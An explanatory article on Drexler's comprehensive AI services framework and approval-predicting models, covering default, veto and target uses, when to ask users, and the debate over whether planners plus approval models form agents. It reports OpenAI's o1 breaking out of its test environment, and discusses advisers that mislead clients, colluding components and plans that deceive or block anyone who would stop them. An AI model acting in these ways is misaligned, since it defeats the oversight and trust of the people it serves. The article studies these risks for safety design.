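# Approval-predicting models as separate components in systems of AI services

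## AI services, approval models and the question of whose goals are served

An approval model is a machine-learning model that predicts, from a description of an action or outcome, how much people would approve or disapprove of it. Other AI systems can consult the model before they act. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposes that advanced AI could take the form of many services with limited jobs, and that one of these could be an approval model for the others to use.

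Approval models are attractive because they let people decide what they want done while keeping the system from doing it in ways they would hate. But a system that consults a prediction of what people want might end up pursuing predicted approval instead of serving the people themselves. Whether this happens depends on what the system uses the prediction for.

### Services and bounded tasks

Drexler defines services as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a summary of Drexler's report with the same title, defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources, in bounded time. The task therefore has a point at which it is done, a limit on the computing power, money and access it uses, and a deadline.

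The standard example is translation. A translation system turns one string of characters into another. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that such a system should ideally know everything about the world and about human beings, because a translator who understands chemistry translates a chemistry book better. That knowledge does not widen the task. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) makes the point for lay readers, saying that a superintelligent Google Translate would still be a translation app. Seizing more computers or guarding against being switched off would not help the system translate a sentence, and developers who optimize it for quality and efficiency would remove such activity as waste.

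Boundedness is a limit on the task, and a system with a bounded task may still know a great deal. A task can also have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, yet a system could pursue it by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal of playing the "best possible" game sets no point at which to stop. A service can have a bounded task and still be an agent in the ordinary sense of something that plans and acts in the world. Drexler counts self-driving cars as agents, for example, and taking one passenger to one address is a bounded task.

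Drexler concedes that it is an open question how many tasks can be as clearly bounded as translation. Planning is a difficult case because a planner can finish its own work on time but produce a plan that has no such limits. Wei Dai argued this point in the comments on Shah's summary, using the example of a service asked for a plan to cure cancer.

Drexler uses the term comprehensive AI services (CAIS) for general AI built out of services. CAIS is a growing set of services, including services that develop new ones. When someone needs a task done that no existing service covers, the development services produce one that does it. The set as a whole can therefore take on any task, though no single service can.

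Drexler wanted to replace the picture of AI as a single agent with open-ended goals, which improves its own abilities and acts to bring about some state of the world over an indefinite future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2014 that agents with very different final goals would tend to share certain subgoals, including staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping their goals intact. An agent that plans for the long-term success of its present goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal, because it would then stop pursuing the old one. A translation service has no such long-term goal to protect. It translates a text when a client requests it, and the next client may want something else.

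This picture is dated in one respect. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett (2023) objected that Drexler had neglected foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report had given Barnett the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task. Drexler's definition of a service still holds, because it depends on what a service does for a client and leaves open how engineers build it. One model could plan a trip in one call and predict approval in the next. But the planner and the approval predictor would then be separate in role more than in machinery, and they might share the same mistakes. Drexler still holds the core of the view, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", which people can steer through structured workflows.

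### Why a system would need to predict approval

A system that takes its goals from people needs their time, and they have little of it. For example, a user might ask a travel-booking service for the cheapest trip from London to Lisbon that arrives before a meeting at noon on Monday, returns on Thursday and costs no more than £600. The planner, the part of the service that proposes and chooses trips, finds twenty outward flights, twenty return flights and fifteen hotels. That makes 6,000 combinations, and the user would need nearly seventeen hours to judge them all at ten seconds each.

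A fuller request would not have solved the problem, because nobody thinks to write down that the trip should not include a night on an airport floor, or that the service should not enter a false date of birth to get a youth fare. Drexler argues more generally that explicit rules and direct instructions seem inadequate wherever good behaviour requires a broad understanding of human preferences.

Human attention is also scarce in more serious work such as biomedical research, which calls for strong human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of clinical use. Drexler suggests that models of human concerns could direct that attention to the parts of a research plan that need it. Such a model might predict whether people would care about something more reliably than whether they would approve of it. When it predicts concern but approval remains uncertain, the system should stop and ask.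 Drexler argues for this approach but does not measure how much attention an approval model would save, or how often it would fail to consult people when it should.

### The approval model as a function

Drexler writes the approval model as a function, "Outcome → Predicted human approval", in a list of other predictive models. One of the others takes an action and the present state of the world and gives a predicted outcome. The two fit together. If *s* is the present state, *a* an action under consideration, *F* the forecasting model and *A* the approval model, then the score of the action is

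*A*(*F*(*s*, *a*)).

Errors can enter either when forecasting a plan's outcome or when predicting whether people would approve of that outcome. Suppose the planner proposes a trip with a thirty-five-minute connection and the traveller is forecast to make it. The approval model correctly gives the forecast outcome a high score, but the first flight lands late and the traveller misses the connection. Drexler also distinguishes predicting an event from predicting what people would think of it, so an approval model can be good at judging a plan's intended consequences but useless against consequences that nobody foresaw.

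An approval-predicting model of this kind runs only when another system calls it. In Drexler's example, a user chooses a car's destination, and predictions of human approval inform how the car steers on the way there.

An approval model can output more than a single number. In the 2018 talk, Drexler described a model that predicts whether people would care about something and, if so, whether they would widely agree that it was good, widely agree that it was bad, or be sharply divided. Whose approval the model predicts also matters. In the talk, a personal service learns what its user wants and separately consults a model of what other people are likely to object to. For the trip to Lisbon, a score between 0 and 1 for the user's own approval is enough for most purposes.

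### Default, veto and target

Suppose the planner has narrowed the search to three trips, with these (invented) scores:

| Trip | Price | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting flights with a night in the airport, then a hostel | £290 | 0.15 |
| Early direct flight, plain hotel near the meeting | £380 | 0.70 |
| Later direct flight, hotel with a river view | £590 | 0.90 |

With no approval model, the service books the trip for £290. That is what the user literally asked for.

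The score can serve as a *default* that fills in what the user left unsaid. The request did not mention sleep, but the model predicts that travellers would disapprove of a night in an airport, so the planner treats the request as including a bed for every night and books the trip for £380. If a student replies that the airport is fine, the planner drops that assumption and books the cheaper trip.

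As a *veto*, the score rejects finished plans. The planner ranks trips by price, as the user asked, and drops any that score below, say, 0.3. The result is again the £380 trip. Unlike a default, which is a guess about the request that the user's instructions replace, a veto is a check on the plan, and the designers decide whether the user can override it. Drexler envisions both uses in design services, where the model would ensure that designs include standard useful features and exclude options with predictable, very unwelcome side effects. Shah calls the veto a "sanity check" on plans.

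When the score is the *target*, the planner searches for the trip with the highest predicted approval and books the one for £590. The user had asked for the cheapest trip, but that request affects the choice only as far as the approval model accounts for it. A better model, which gave the request its proper weight, would have scored the expensive trip lower. The result therefore depends on the quality of the prediction, because the planner uses predicted approval as a proxy for what the user wants and has no other standard for detecting when that proxy is wrong.

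A veto with a high enough threshold can act like a target. If the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.85, only the £590 trip is left, so the veto produces the same booking as the target. A designer who calls the score a safety check therefore conveys little without also giving the threshold.

### Three tests of external ends

A system's ends are external when people outside it supply its goals and can change or withdraw them. Three tests help to tell whether this is so. Drexler does not propose these tests himself, though parts of his argument are relevant to them.

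One way to tell whose goals a service is serving is to ask who supplied the goal. When a user asks for the cheapest way to reach Lisbon before noon on Monday, the goal comes from the user. If the service instead finds an empty week in the user's calendar, predicts that the user would approve of a holiday and books one, the goal comes from the prediction, even if the user is delighted with the holiday.

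Another test is whether the system's actions change when the user's mind does. For example, a user may no longer want to go to Lisbon because a meeting has moved online. If the ends are external to the service, telling it so is enough to stop the booking. If the service acts on predicted approval, the booking stops only if the news changes the prediction, and a model trained on last year's trips may still give Lisbon a high score. A controlled version of the test would change what the user wants while holding the prediction fixed, then do the reverse, and see which change affects the bookings.

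It also matters whether the user can overrule the predictor, for example whether the service will book the £290 trip with a night in the airport if the user picks it from the three. Drexler expects people with real authority to insist on this control. In the talk, which takes military strategy as its hard case, the top decision makers "don't want a system guessing what they want". They want good options with the trade-offs laid out, and a system able to make excellent decisions should be able to suggest excellent options. This forecast is about what powerful people will demand, so it is less reassuring for users of a cheap booking app, who have to accept the product as it is.

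Users must be able to overrule a prediction about what they want, but not a veto based on other people's objections. For example, a user should not be able to override a service's refusal to enter a false date of birth. A service that refuses still serves external goals, because the rule also comes from people outside the system.

Using predicted approval to set a default easily passes all three tests, provided the user can see the default. Using it to veto actions leaves the choice of goal with the user, but becomes a problem when nobody can override a mistaken veto. Using it as a target is harder to classify. The user still makes the request and can still cancel the booking, but the prediction determines what the service does in between.

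Drexler argues that an approval model can remain a separate component, which other services consult while they carry out bounded tasks for people who control the goals. Critics reply that a planner combined with an approval model is a goal-seeking agent, even if neither is one alone, and that its goal is its own estimate of approval. Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, has argued for choosing each action by the rating a human overseer would give it after long consideration. He argues that mistakes in such a system would do less harm than mistakes in a goal that a system was built to pursue.

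## Drexler's case for approval models as separate components

Drexler expects machine learning that can absorb huge amounts of text and video to arrive before advanced AI agents. Developers might use that technology to build agents, but they do not need agents to create it. A broad model of human approval could therefore exist before anyone builds an agent that should consult one.

### Learning approval from the written record

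The idea of learning approval from text comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell said that AI systems could learn what people approve of by reading as well as by watching, because "almost everything ever written down is about people doing things" and about what other people thought of it. Drexler cites a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview with Russell, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, for this idea. In the interview, Russell argues for AI that is "provably aligned" with human values, and admits that the phrase is provocative because proof and human values seem not to belong together. Learning from text at least removes the need for someone to define those values first.

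Drexler lists many possible sources for training approval models, including news, history, legal codes, court records, advice columns, sitcoms, social media, moral philosophy and science fiction. An advice column describes a situation and judges it. A court record also describes the circumstances that made an act better or worse. Science fiction contains reactions to technologies that do not exist yet, which helps a model that must judge plans nobody has tried. Drexler estimates that existing text and video reflect millions of person-years of real and imagined events and people's responses to them.

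Developers would have to extract pairs of events and responses from this material and decide whose responses count. Legal codes mostly record what a society forbids, and novels can portray criminals sympathetically. Russell raised related worries in an essay for the website Edge, where he described humans as inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, with values that vary by region. He added that nobody yet understands how much more harm small errors in machines' values would cause as the machines got better at making decisions. But he saw the abundance of data on human actions and attitudes as a reason for optimism.

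To find cases where the model predicts approval wrongly, Drexler proposes a contest in which members of the public try to "fool the AI". One participant might describe a nurse who lies to a patient's violent ex-husband about where the patient is. If the model predicts disapproval and most people in fact approve of the lie, the case becomes training data. The contest thus collects cases that the model gets wrong, which ordinary text would supply only by chance. However, it only tests situations that participants think of, and a planner may produce stranger plans.

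### What services would use the model for

Besides setting defaults and vetoing plans, an approval model could help a design service decide what to ask its client. If the model predicts that people will care about the noise of a new ventilation system, the service can ask the client about it before finishing the design. Drexler also wants services to report a proposal's risks and possible failures to users and regulators, and to watch for unwelcome effects once the system is in use. Knowing what people care about helps with both tasks, because a list of every conceivable effect would be too long to read.

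A similar problem affects proposals for low-impact AI, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong has studied. These proposals aim to make a system avoid large side effects, but every action has countless effects. A delivery robot stirs the air, warms the pavement slightly and may block a wheelchair ramp. A rule that counted all these changes equally would be useless. Drexler points out that a model of human approval implies a model of which effects people consider significant, so it could identify the blocked ramp as an effect that matters.

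Drexler also suggests that a general approval model could help the approval-guided agents Paul Christiano has proposed. A human overseer can rate only some actions, and the general model would help the agent interpret those ratings in unfamiliar situations. This use comes closest to making approval the target. In the other uses Drexler describes, the model informs a choice that a person or another service makes for other reasons.

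*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, lists the approval model as one of seven features that could make AI services safer. The list also includes competition between systems and the use of some systems to criticize the proposals of others.

### The argument in steps

The case for keeping the approval model separate is spread over several parts of Drexler's report. Put together, it runs as follows:

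1. A fixed predictor returns a score when another program calls it. It does not act on the world and has no goals there.
2. Developers can test such a predictor apart from any system that has goals.
3. Developers build and update the predictor separately from its use, so it cannot alter itself in response to the effects of its own scores.
4. The service that consults the predictor has a bounded task, which a user sets.
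5. The combined system can therefore use broad knowledge of human approval while its goals still come from the user.

Drexler compares a fixed predictor to a translation system, partly in reply to an argument from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Drexler argues that this doesn't mean any highly intelligent system will try to push the world towards the outcomes it values most, because the conditions are very easy to meet. An agent meets them if it does nothing, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once, so we can infer little from the theorem about what a system will do. Greater knowledge can improve a predictor's scores without giving it a goal.

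Keeping an approval model fixed also limits its ability to collude with other systems. It could exchange lenient scores for a later benefit only if it could remember the exchange or adapt to the planner's behaviour. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, writes that using fixed models on a series of problems yields "history-blind, single-move decisions". Giving an approval model a memory, or letting it keep learning from each user, removes some of this protection.

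An approval predictor is easier to test when it is a separate component. If a single agent both plans and predicts approval, and its predictions do well in a test, it may be a good predictor or it may be giving the answers that will get it deployed. Drexler argues that testing the predictor separately avoids this ambiguity. Developers can describe cases that the model has not seen, collect people's actual judgements and compare them with the predictions.

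Even if developers test 1,000 randomly chosen cases and find no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as about 0.3 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a travel planner that scored 6,000 combinations of flights and hotels would encounter about 18 serious mistakes. This estimate assumes that the planner's options resemble the test cases.

Separating development from use is meant to prevent what Drexler calls "perverse feedback loops involving self-modification". A system that could adjust its own approval model might make the model more lenient, and more of its plans would then pass. This cannot happen if the model is fixed while services consult it. But Drexler also expects developers to upgrade services using what they learn from large numbers of users. Feedback can therefore still reach the model by a longer route, from users' reactions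 to a new training set and then to the next version. Developers can inspect the data and test the new version, but the earlier version's recommendations may already have changed people's reactions.

Drexler's argument depends mostly on the planner having a bounded task. Even if a predictor is fixed, well tested and insulated from feedback, a planner can still use its score as a target and search for whatever scores highest. Drexler's system avoids this by giving the planner a different task, with limits on its purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects. Approval models can help developers write those limits, since predicted disapproval suggests what a service should be forbidden to do. Drexler argues separately that a collection of services need not form a single agent, a claim critics dispute.

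### How a car would consult the model

In the self-driving car example, suppose a user chooses the railway station as the destination and the car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street. The planner considers passing with half a metre to spare or waiting twenty seconds for the street to widen. A forecasting model predicts the results of each manoeuvre, the approval model scores the predictions, and the steering system takes the scores into account. If the user decides to go to the airport instead, the car changes course without any change to the approval model.

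Drexler gives the example in a single sentence, which leaves open how the car should combine scores when it is unsure what will happen. One obvious method is to take an average weighted by probability. If *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*) is the forecast probability of outcome *o* after action *a* in state *s*, and *A*(*o*) is the predicted approval of that outcome, then the action's score is

Σ *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*) × *A*(*o*),

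with the sum running over all the outcomes in the forecast.

This method can give bad results when an action carries a small risk of disaster. Suppose approval runs from 0 to 1, and passing has a 99 percent chance of a clean pass, which scores 0.6, and a 1 percent chance of a collision, which scores 0. The average is 0.594. Waiting is certain to be safe but slightly annoying, and scores 0.55, so the method favors passing. Yet hardly anyone would approve of a 1 percent chance of hitting a cyclist to save twenty seconds. The scale is too narrow to reflect how much worse a collision is than a delay. A designer could allow scores far below zero for disasters, or have the model score the whole gamble, including its risks.

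An approval model cannot score an outcome that is missing from the forecast, whatever scale is used. For example, it cannot account for a child standing behind a parked van if the forecasting model did not include that possibility. The approval model can still evaluate what a plan is meant to do.

An approval model guards better against openly bad plans than against accidents or misleading descriptions. This is useful because many of the most feared AI plans are openly bad. Drexler discusses an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. An approval model given a plan that included kidnapping would predict strong disapproval. But it would predict approval for a trial of a drug that damages the heart ten years later if nobody had foreseen the damage, and for the kidnapping if the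 planner described it as "recruiting subjects".

### Concern, approval and when to ask

Suppose a town is considering closing a street to cars, and half the residents would strongly approve while the other half would strongly disapprove. On a scale from −1 for strong disapproval to 1 for strong approval, the average is 0. Repainting the inside of a cupboard in the town hall also averages 0, because nobody cares. Averaging the strength of the reactions, ignoring their signs, gives 1 for the street and 0 for the cupboard. This second average measures concern. A model can predict confidently that a resident will care about the street without being able to predict which side the resident will take.

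Drexler would have the service ask a person when the model predicts concern but is unsure about approval. He wants this to happen without overuse of human advice but does not give a formula. A simple one from decision theory is to ask when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of interrupting. Let *q* be the probability that the user cares, *w* the probability that the service's best guess is wrong if the user does care, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of an interruption. The service should ask when

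*q* × *w* × *L* > *c*.

The formula assumes that a wrong guess costs nothing if the user does not care, and that the user's answer settles the matter.

For the trip to Lisbon, suppose that each interruption costs the user £2 worth of time and attention. The other figures here are also invented:

| Service's best guess | User cares (*q*) | Guess is wrong (*w*) | Cost if wrong (*L*) | Expected cost | Ask? |
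|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user would like an aisle seat | 0.20 | 0.50 | £5 | £0.50 | No |
| The user would get up at 4 a.m. to save money | 0.90 | 0.40 | £40 | £14.40 | Yes |
| The user would let an unfamiliar website store their passport details for a discount | 0.80 | 0.05 | £300 | £12.00 | Yes |
| The user would not want to enter a false date of birth | 0.99 | 0.01 | £100 | £0.99 | No |

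Confidence alone is a poor guide to when the service should ask the user. The service has only a 50 percent chance of guessing the right seat, but too little depends on the seat to justify a question. The false date of birth matters a great deal to the user, but the service can be confident enough to leave it out without asking. The service is 95 percent sure of its guess about the passport details, but should still ask because a mistake would be serious.

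Asking can also become worthwhile when the answer applies to several trips. If the user's choice of seat would hold for the next ten, the expected cost of guessing rises from £0.50 to £5, which is more than the £2 cost of asking. Drexler similarly argues that a service that learns from many users' advice needs to ask each of them less often.

The rule depends heavily on the estimate of concern. If the model estimated a 0.1 chance, instead of 0.8, that the user cares about the passport details, the expected cost would fall to £1.50 and the service would go ahead without asking. Drexler's claim that concern is easier to predict than approval is plausible for familiar matters such as privacy and money. It is less plausible for new kinds of action, where the model may have little evidence about either concern or approval. If the model misses a concern, the service will not ask the user about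 it.

### Where broad tasks bring the old problem back

Drexler accepts that approval models will work better for some tasks than for others. The criteria for approval may be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He writes that the classic problems of value alignment return for these broader tasks. Value alignment means getting an AI system to act according to human values, which is difficult partly because nobody can state those values completely.

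Nearly everyone agrees that a car should not hit a cyclist, but if a service is redesigning a country's pension system, people's approval will depend on their age, income and politics. Drexler says that models for broad use would also have to account for people's approval and disapproval of one another's preferences. For example, some people might resent how others would spend their pension money. More data could show how many people feel this way, but not how much their resentment should lower a plan's score.

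Drexler still expects approval models to help with part of the problem. A system might satisfy the wording of a goal in a way that the people who set it would hate, which Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. For example, a system told to eliminate unemployment might propose making it illegal not to work. Such a system mainly lacks common sense about what people find acceptable, and an approval model could supply much of it.

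For larger undertakings, Drexler proposes dividing the work among separate systems. In biomedical research, different services would develop techniques, run experiments and model biological systems, while patients, physicians, regulators and legislatures would keep their present roles in deciding what to do with the results. Each service could then consult the approval model on narrower questions, such as whether people would object to a particular experiment. This makes the model's work easier, but it doesn't narrow the hardest decisions, such as whether to fund cancer research or malaria research, which are left to human institutions.

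Drexler also warns that systems that give people what they think they want can still do harm, and compares them to foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health. Even a model that predicted people's first reactions perfectly might score such a product highly. Designers would need to predict informed approval, meaning what people would approve of if they understood the product and its consequences. Most of the written record contains opinions from people who lacked that understanding.

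### How Drexler's view has changed

In 2023 Drexler looked back at the report and concluded that large language models now provided models of human approval, which developers could improve and apply. Training on general text had taught these models about approval, so nobody had needed to build a special predictor from law, fiction and advice columns. Drexler suggested that an AI system that at least tried to serve people could consult such a model and conclude that it should not maximize paperclip production, or make people happy by forcing brain surgery on them. He added that most nightmares about AI involve serious crimes, so consulting the law would also help.

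These are easy cases, and the suggestion applies only to a system whose goal is already to serve people. The approval model only supplies knowledge, so something else has to make the planner use it.

Language models also complicate the claim that a predictor has no goals. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, notes that their training data contains many examples of people who want to survive, gain power and pursue long-term plans. The models learn these patterns and can reproduce them in some contexts. Drexler thinks developers can modify this behaviour, unlike the survival drive that animals evolved. Still, a language model used to predict approval is more complex than the fixed function in the 2019 report, and developers would need to test whether it does anything besides predict.

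Drexler's later designs also depend less on any single predictor. In *The Open Agency Model*, his essay on organizing AI systems for large tasks, people prompt several models with their goals, and the models propose plans. A varied set of critics then helps select a plan, and other systems carry it out in limited steps. In one of his examples, travel planning, the bounded task is making the reservations. The roles are separate, but the same very capable model could in principle fill all of them.

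The critics add more safety the more they differ from one another. If each of three critics misses one bad plan in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one bad plan in a thousand. If they run on the same model and share its blind spots, the figure could be close to one in ten. Drexler asks for critics that are diverse and independent, so giving one model three different prompts may not be enough.

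Drexler now proposes that people choose between plans, while competing AI systems point out problems and discuss the options. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps this arrangement and says that safety should come from a structure in which "no component is critical". It does not mention approval models. In issue 441 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing before ChatGPT that the first truly powerful AI would come as a set of interacting services. That supports Drexler's general picture but is not evidence that approval models make such services safe.

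The largest change is in Drexler's main concern. In 2019 he listed seductive and addictive services as one risk among several. By late 2025, his main concern was that AI systems would evolve towards "pleasing humans", catastrophically weakening people's judgement, abilities and control over their lives. Developers keep the systems that users like, much as breeders keep the animals that suit them. Social media shows how this kind of selection can do harm even when the software has no goals of its own and does what its developers selected it to do.

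An approval model could come under the same pressure. If a company tries several versions and keeps the one that leads to the happiest customer reviews, the chosen model may be biased towards whatever pleases people at the time. Freezing the model before release would prevent further changes but would also preserve that bias.

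## The objection that a planner and an approval model together form a goal-seeking agent

Drexler defends the approval model by examining it on its own, and the planner by limiting its task. His critics reply that nobody will use either one alone. The approval model supplies a score, the planner looks for actions that score well, and another program carries out the best one. Together they choose actions for their effects on the world, and most people would call such a system an agent. If the critics are right, engineers who keep the approval model separate are still building an agent, though in a different way.

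### The older argument over tools and agents

The dispute began before Drexler's report. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. He compared two kinds of program that both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then explains the calculation to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers who can separate the two steps can always choose to build the tool, but anyone else can turn it into an agent by replacing its last step.

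Scott Alexander concluded in *Book Review* that Drexler's view is roughly this idea combined with an older one about an ecosystem of many AI systems. Several people who saw the review disagreed and pointed to two earlier essays against tool AI, by Gwern Branwen and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that tools will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

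Branwen also argues that the ability to act makes a system better at predicting, because it can choose which data to collect. A travel service that can query airlines, hold a seat for an hour and track fares will find cheaper trips than one that works from a fixed list. An agent can also match any tool by declining to act, provided it has learned when acting does not help.

These arguments count more against Karnofsky's tools than against Drexler's services. A service that holds a seat is acting, but its task still ends when the user has a trip. Branwen gives good reasons to expect systems that act without asking, but showing that their goals will have no end point would take a further argument.

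Drexler also thinks the economic pressure to give AI systems control is weaker for large decisions. He expects people to do so where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. But people can choose a strategy slowly even if it calls for fast action. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, though the strategy includes very rapid counterstrikes. Similarly, a traveller might let a service buy a fare that expires in five minutes, but still take a week to decide whether to go to Lisbon.

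In a 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky questioned whether a human check makes a planner safe. Suppose a planner recommends a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People cannot work out for themselves how the protein will fold, so whoever approves the plan must trust the planner's report. Developers could reward the planner for explanations that lead to good results, but a false explanation might then score better than a true one if people would act on the false one.

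Drexler's answer to this problem is to optimize advice on the assumption that the client will follow it. Let *v*(*x*) be the value of the result if the client follows advice *x*, and *p*(*x*) the probability that the client follows it. If ignored advice is worth nothing, an adviser optimized for results maximizes *p*(*x*) × *v*(*x*). Drexler would have the adviser maximize *v*(*x*) alone.

For example, suppose a trip would be worth 10 to the user, who has a 50 percent chance of accepting it after an honest description and a 90 percent chance after a misleading one. Under the first rule, misleading the user raises the score from 5 to 9. Under the second, the score is 10 either way, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading the user. Drexler warns that competition can bring back the incentive to mislead. A company that keeps the adviser its clients follow most often is again selecting for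 *p*(*x*).

*Tools want to become agents*, an essay from the same debate, describes another way for a tool to turn into an agent. Someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they control. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them, so the best plan may be to put the tool in charge. For a trip to Lisbon, this might mean letting the planner watch fares and book at the right moment, which is harmless. For a plan to cure cancer, it might mean letting the planner run the laboratories.

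### Powerful services and weak services

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the services model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on CAIS* (2019). Ngo agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly everything. He also thinks that a superintelligent set of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent. But he sees a dilemma for designers, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

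A small version of this dilemma could arise on the trip to Lisbon. Suppose one service finds flights and another finds hotels. The flight service saves £40 by choosing a flight that lands after the last train, and the user then pays £60 for a taxi, because neither service was responsible for getting from the airport to the hotel. A single planner that took the whole trip into account would avoid this mistake. It could also find more ways of saving money that the user would hate, so developers would have more to test.

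Ngo doubts that people can divide the hardest tasks into parts with clearly defined jobs. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how several services would share that work. Developers can instead train a system as a whole and let it develop its own internal parts, which often work better than parts people design. But people may not understand what those parts do. Ngo argues that calling them services would offer no protection, since we could also call each lobe of the human brain a service.

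In 2022, Soares put a similar dilemma more bluntly in a reply to an imaginary version of Drexler, which he admitted might misrepresent the real one. If developers split intelligence into services, he expects them either to miss what makes intelligence powerful or to end up with one service so general that it brings back the whole alignment problem. He also expects unified systems to become dangerous before people using limited services could stop them.

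Drexler's model does not require weak services, however. His ideal translator has complete knowledge of chemistry and human beings but still only translates. For the dilemma to hold, critics need to show that a very capable system with a bounded task would be unsafe. Soares states this in his short reply but does not argue for it.

Since 2019, large language models have shown that one system can learn a huge range of skills, which supports Ngo's doubts about dividing the work. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, though he did not think it decisive. But people mostly used those models for particular tasks, as Drexler had predicted.

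A system given a bounded task may still go beyond the means its developers provided. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which had a task with a clear end but broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The same page argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and that companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them. The o1 case alone cannot show how often systems do this, but it suggests that developers should limit a service's access as well as its task.

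Even if every service were safe, something would have to coordinate them. Ngo worries about an overseer service that combines the others to perform whatever task comes up. It would need broad knowledge of the world, and it might need to run for a long time to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it also had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of bounded services. If so, the two would disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with one trained as a whole.

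Ngo also expects companies to remove people from these systems. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. It might then merge the systems and give them an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and takes it more seriously than other ways AI might go wrong. An approval model could reject some of the merged system's plans, but the goal would still be open-ended.

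### When the danger is in the plan

In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai described how someone in a hurry might build an agent out of services. They would take a strategic planning service, remove whatever makes its plans readable to people, optimize it to write plans for other machines to carry out, and ask it to cure cancer. The service could finish on time and within budget and still return a plan that deceives anyone who might interfere or causes human extinction.

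Shah conceded the point and replied that the dangerous subgoals are now "one level up". A planner of this kind has no reason to resist being switched off, because it writes its plan and stops. But the plan may take ten years to carry out and include steps to prevent anyone from stopping the plan. Shah thought this version of the problem was different in kind and easier to address, though he admitted he could not really explain why.

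He did offer some possible reasons. The planner produces such subgoals only if someone asks it to maximize an outcome, so people could ask it to interpret their request sensibly instead of literally. A plan is also easier to inspect than the reasoning inside an agent, and people can inspect it before anyone carries it out. An approval model would be most useful at this stage, since it can score the plan and its forecast consequences. Dai's hurried developer has removed that protection by making the plans unreadable, and a developer willing to do that might leave out the approval model as well.

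Dai then asked why it would be difficult to connect a plan maker to a plan executor and give the executor access to the internet. Shah replied that Drexler probably would not count the result as the kind of agent he was arguing against. Nobody has trained the whole system to pursue one goal, and what it does depends on what someone asks the planner for. Shah accepted that this "does not clearly solve any major problem". But people can still read the plan and check the goal, whereas a fully unified agent might have no readable plans and might not let anyone change its goal.

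Another commenter pointed out that developers could train services together even if the services run separately. If a translation service makes mistakes, for instance, training could adjust the language model it relies on. The commenter suggested that a set of services trained this way would be equivalent to an agent maximizing some utility function. Shah broadly agreed that there was a range of cases between separate services and a unified system, and expected the exchanges between jointly trained services to become harder for people to read.

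Joint training can also let an approval model shape a planner's choices, even if the two components are separate when the service runs. Suppose developers train a travel planner by rewarding it whenever the approval model predicts approval of its trips. The planner may learn to favor trips with river views, and it will keep doing so even if the developers later disconnect the approval model.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), thinks Drexler would never let a service have a task as broad as curing cancer. People would break it into narrower tasks, with help from AI, and reject any they could not evaluate. McCluskey estimates that these checks might delay a cure by anything from hours to months, and expects most people to accept the delay. He also thinks the arrangement relies more on people's judgement about which tasks to assign than on accurate predictions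 of approval, so long as experts know how good the predictions are and restrict access to the riskier services. Dai's scenario begins with someone who ignores those restrictions. McCluskey found it hard to work out how a set of services would handle the cancer example. He gave about a 50 percent chance that the services approach and ordinary vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI.

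### Whether two services make one agent

Drexler calls the case for treating any system of capable AI agents as a single agent "extraordinarily weak". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rationality are so easy to meet that he infers little about even a single system that meets them. A group of rational agents also need not behave like a single rational agent, because there is no standard way to combine their preferences into one utility function.

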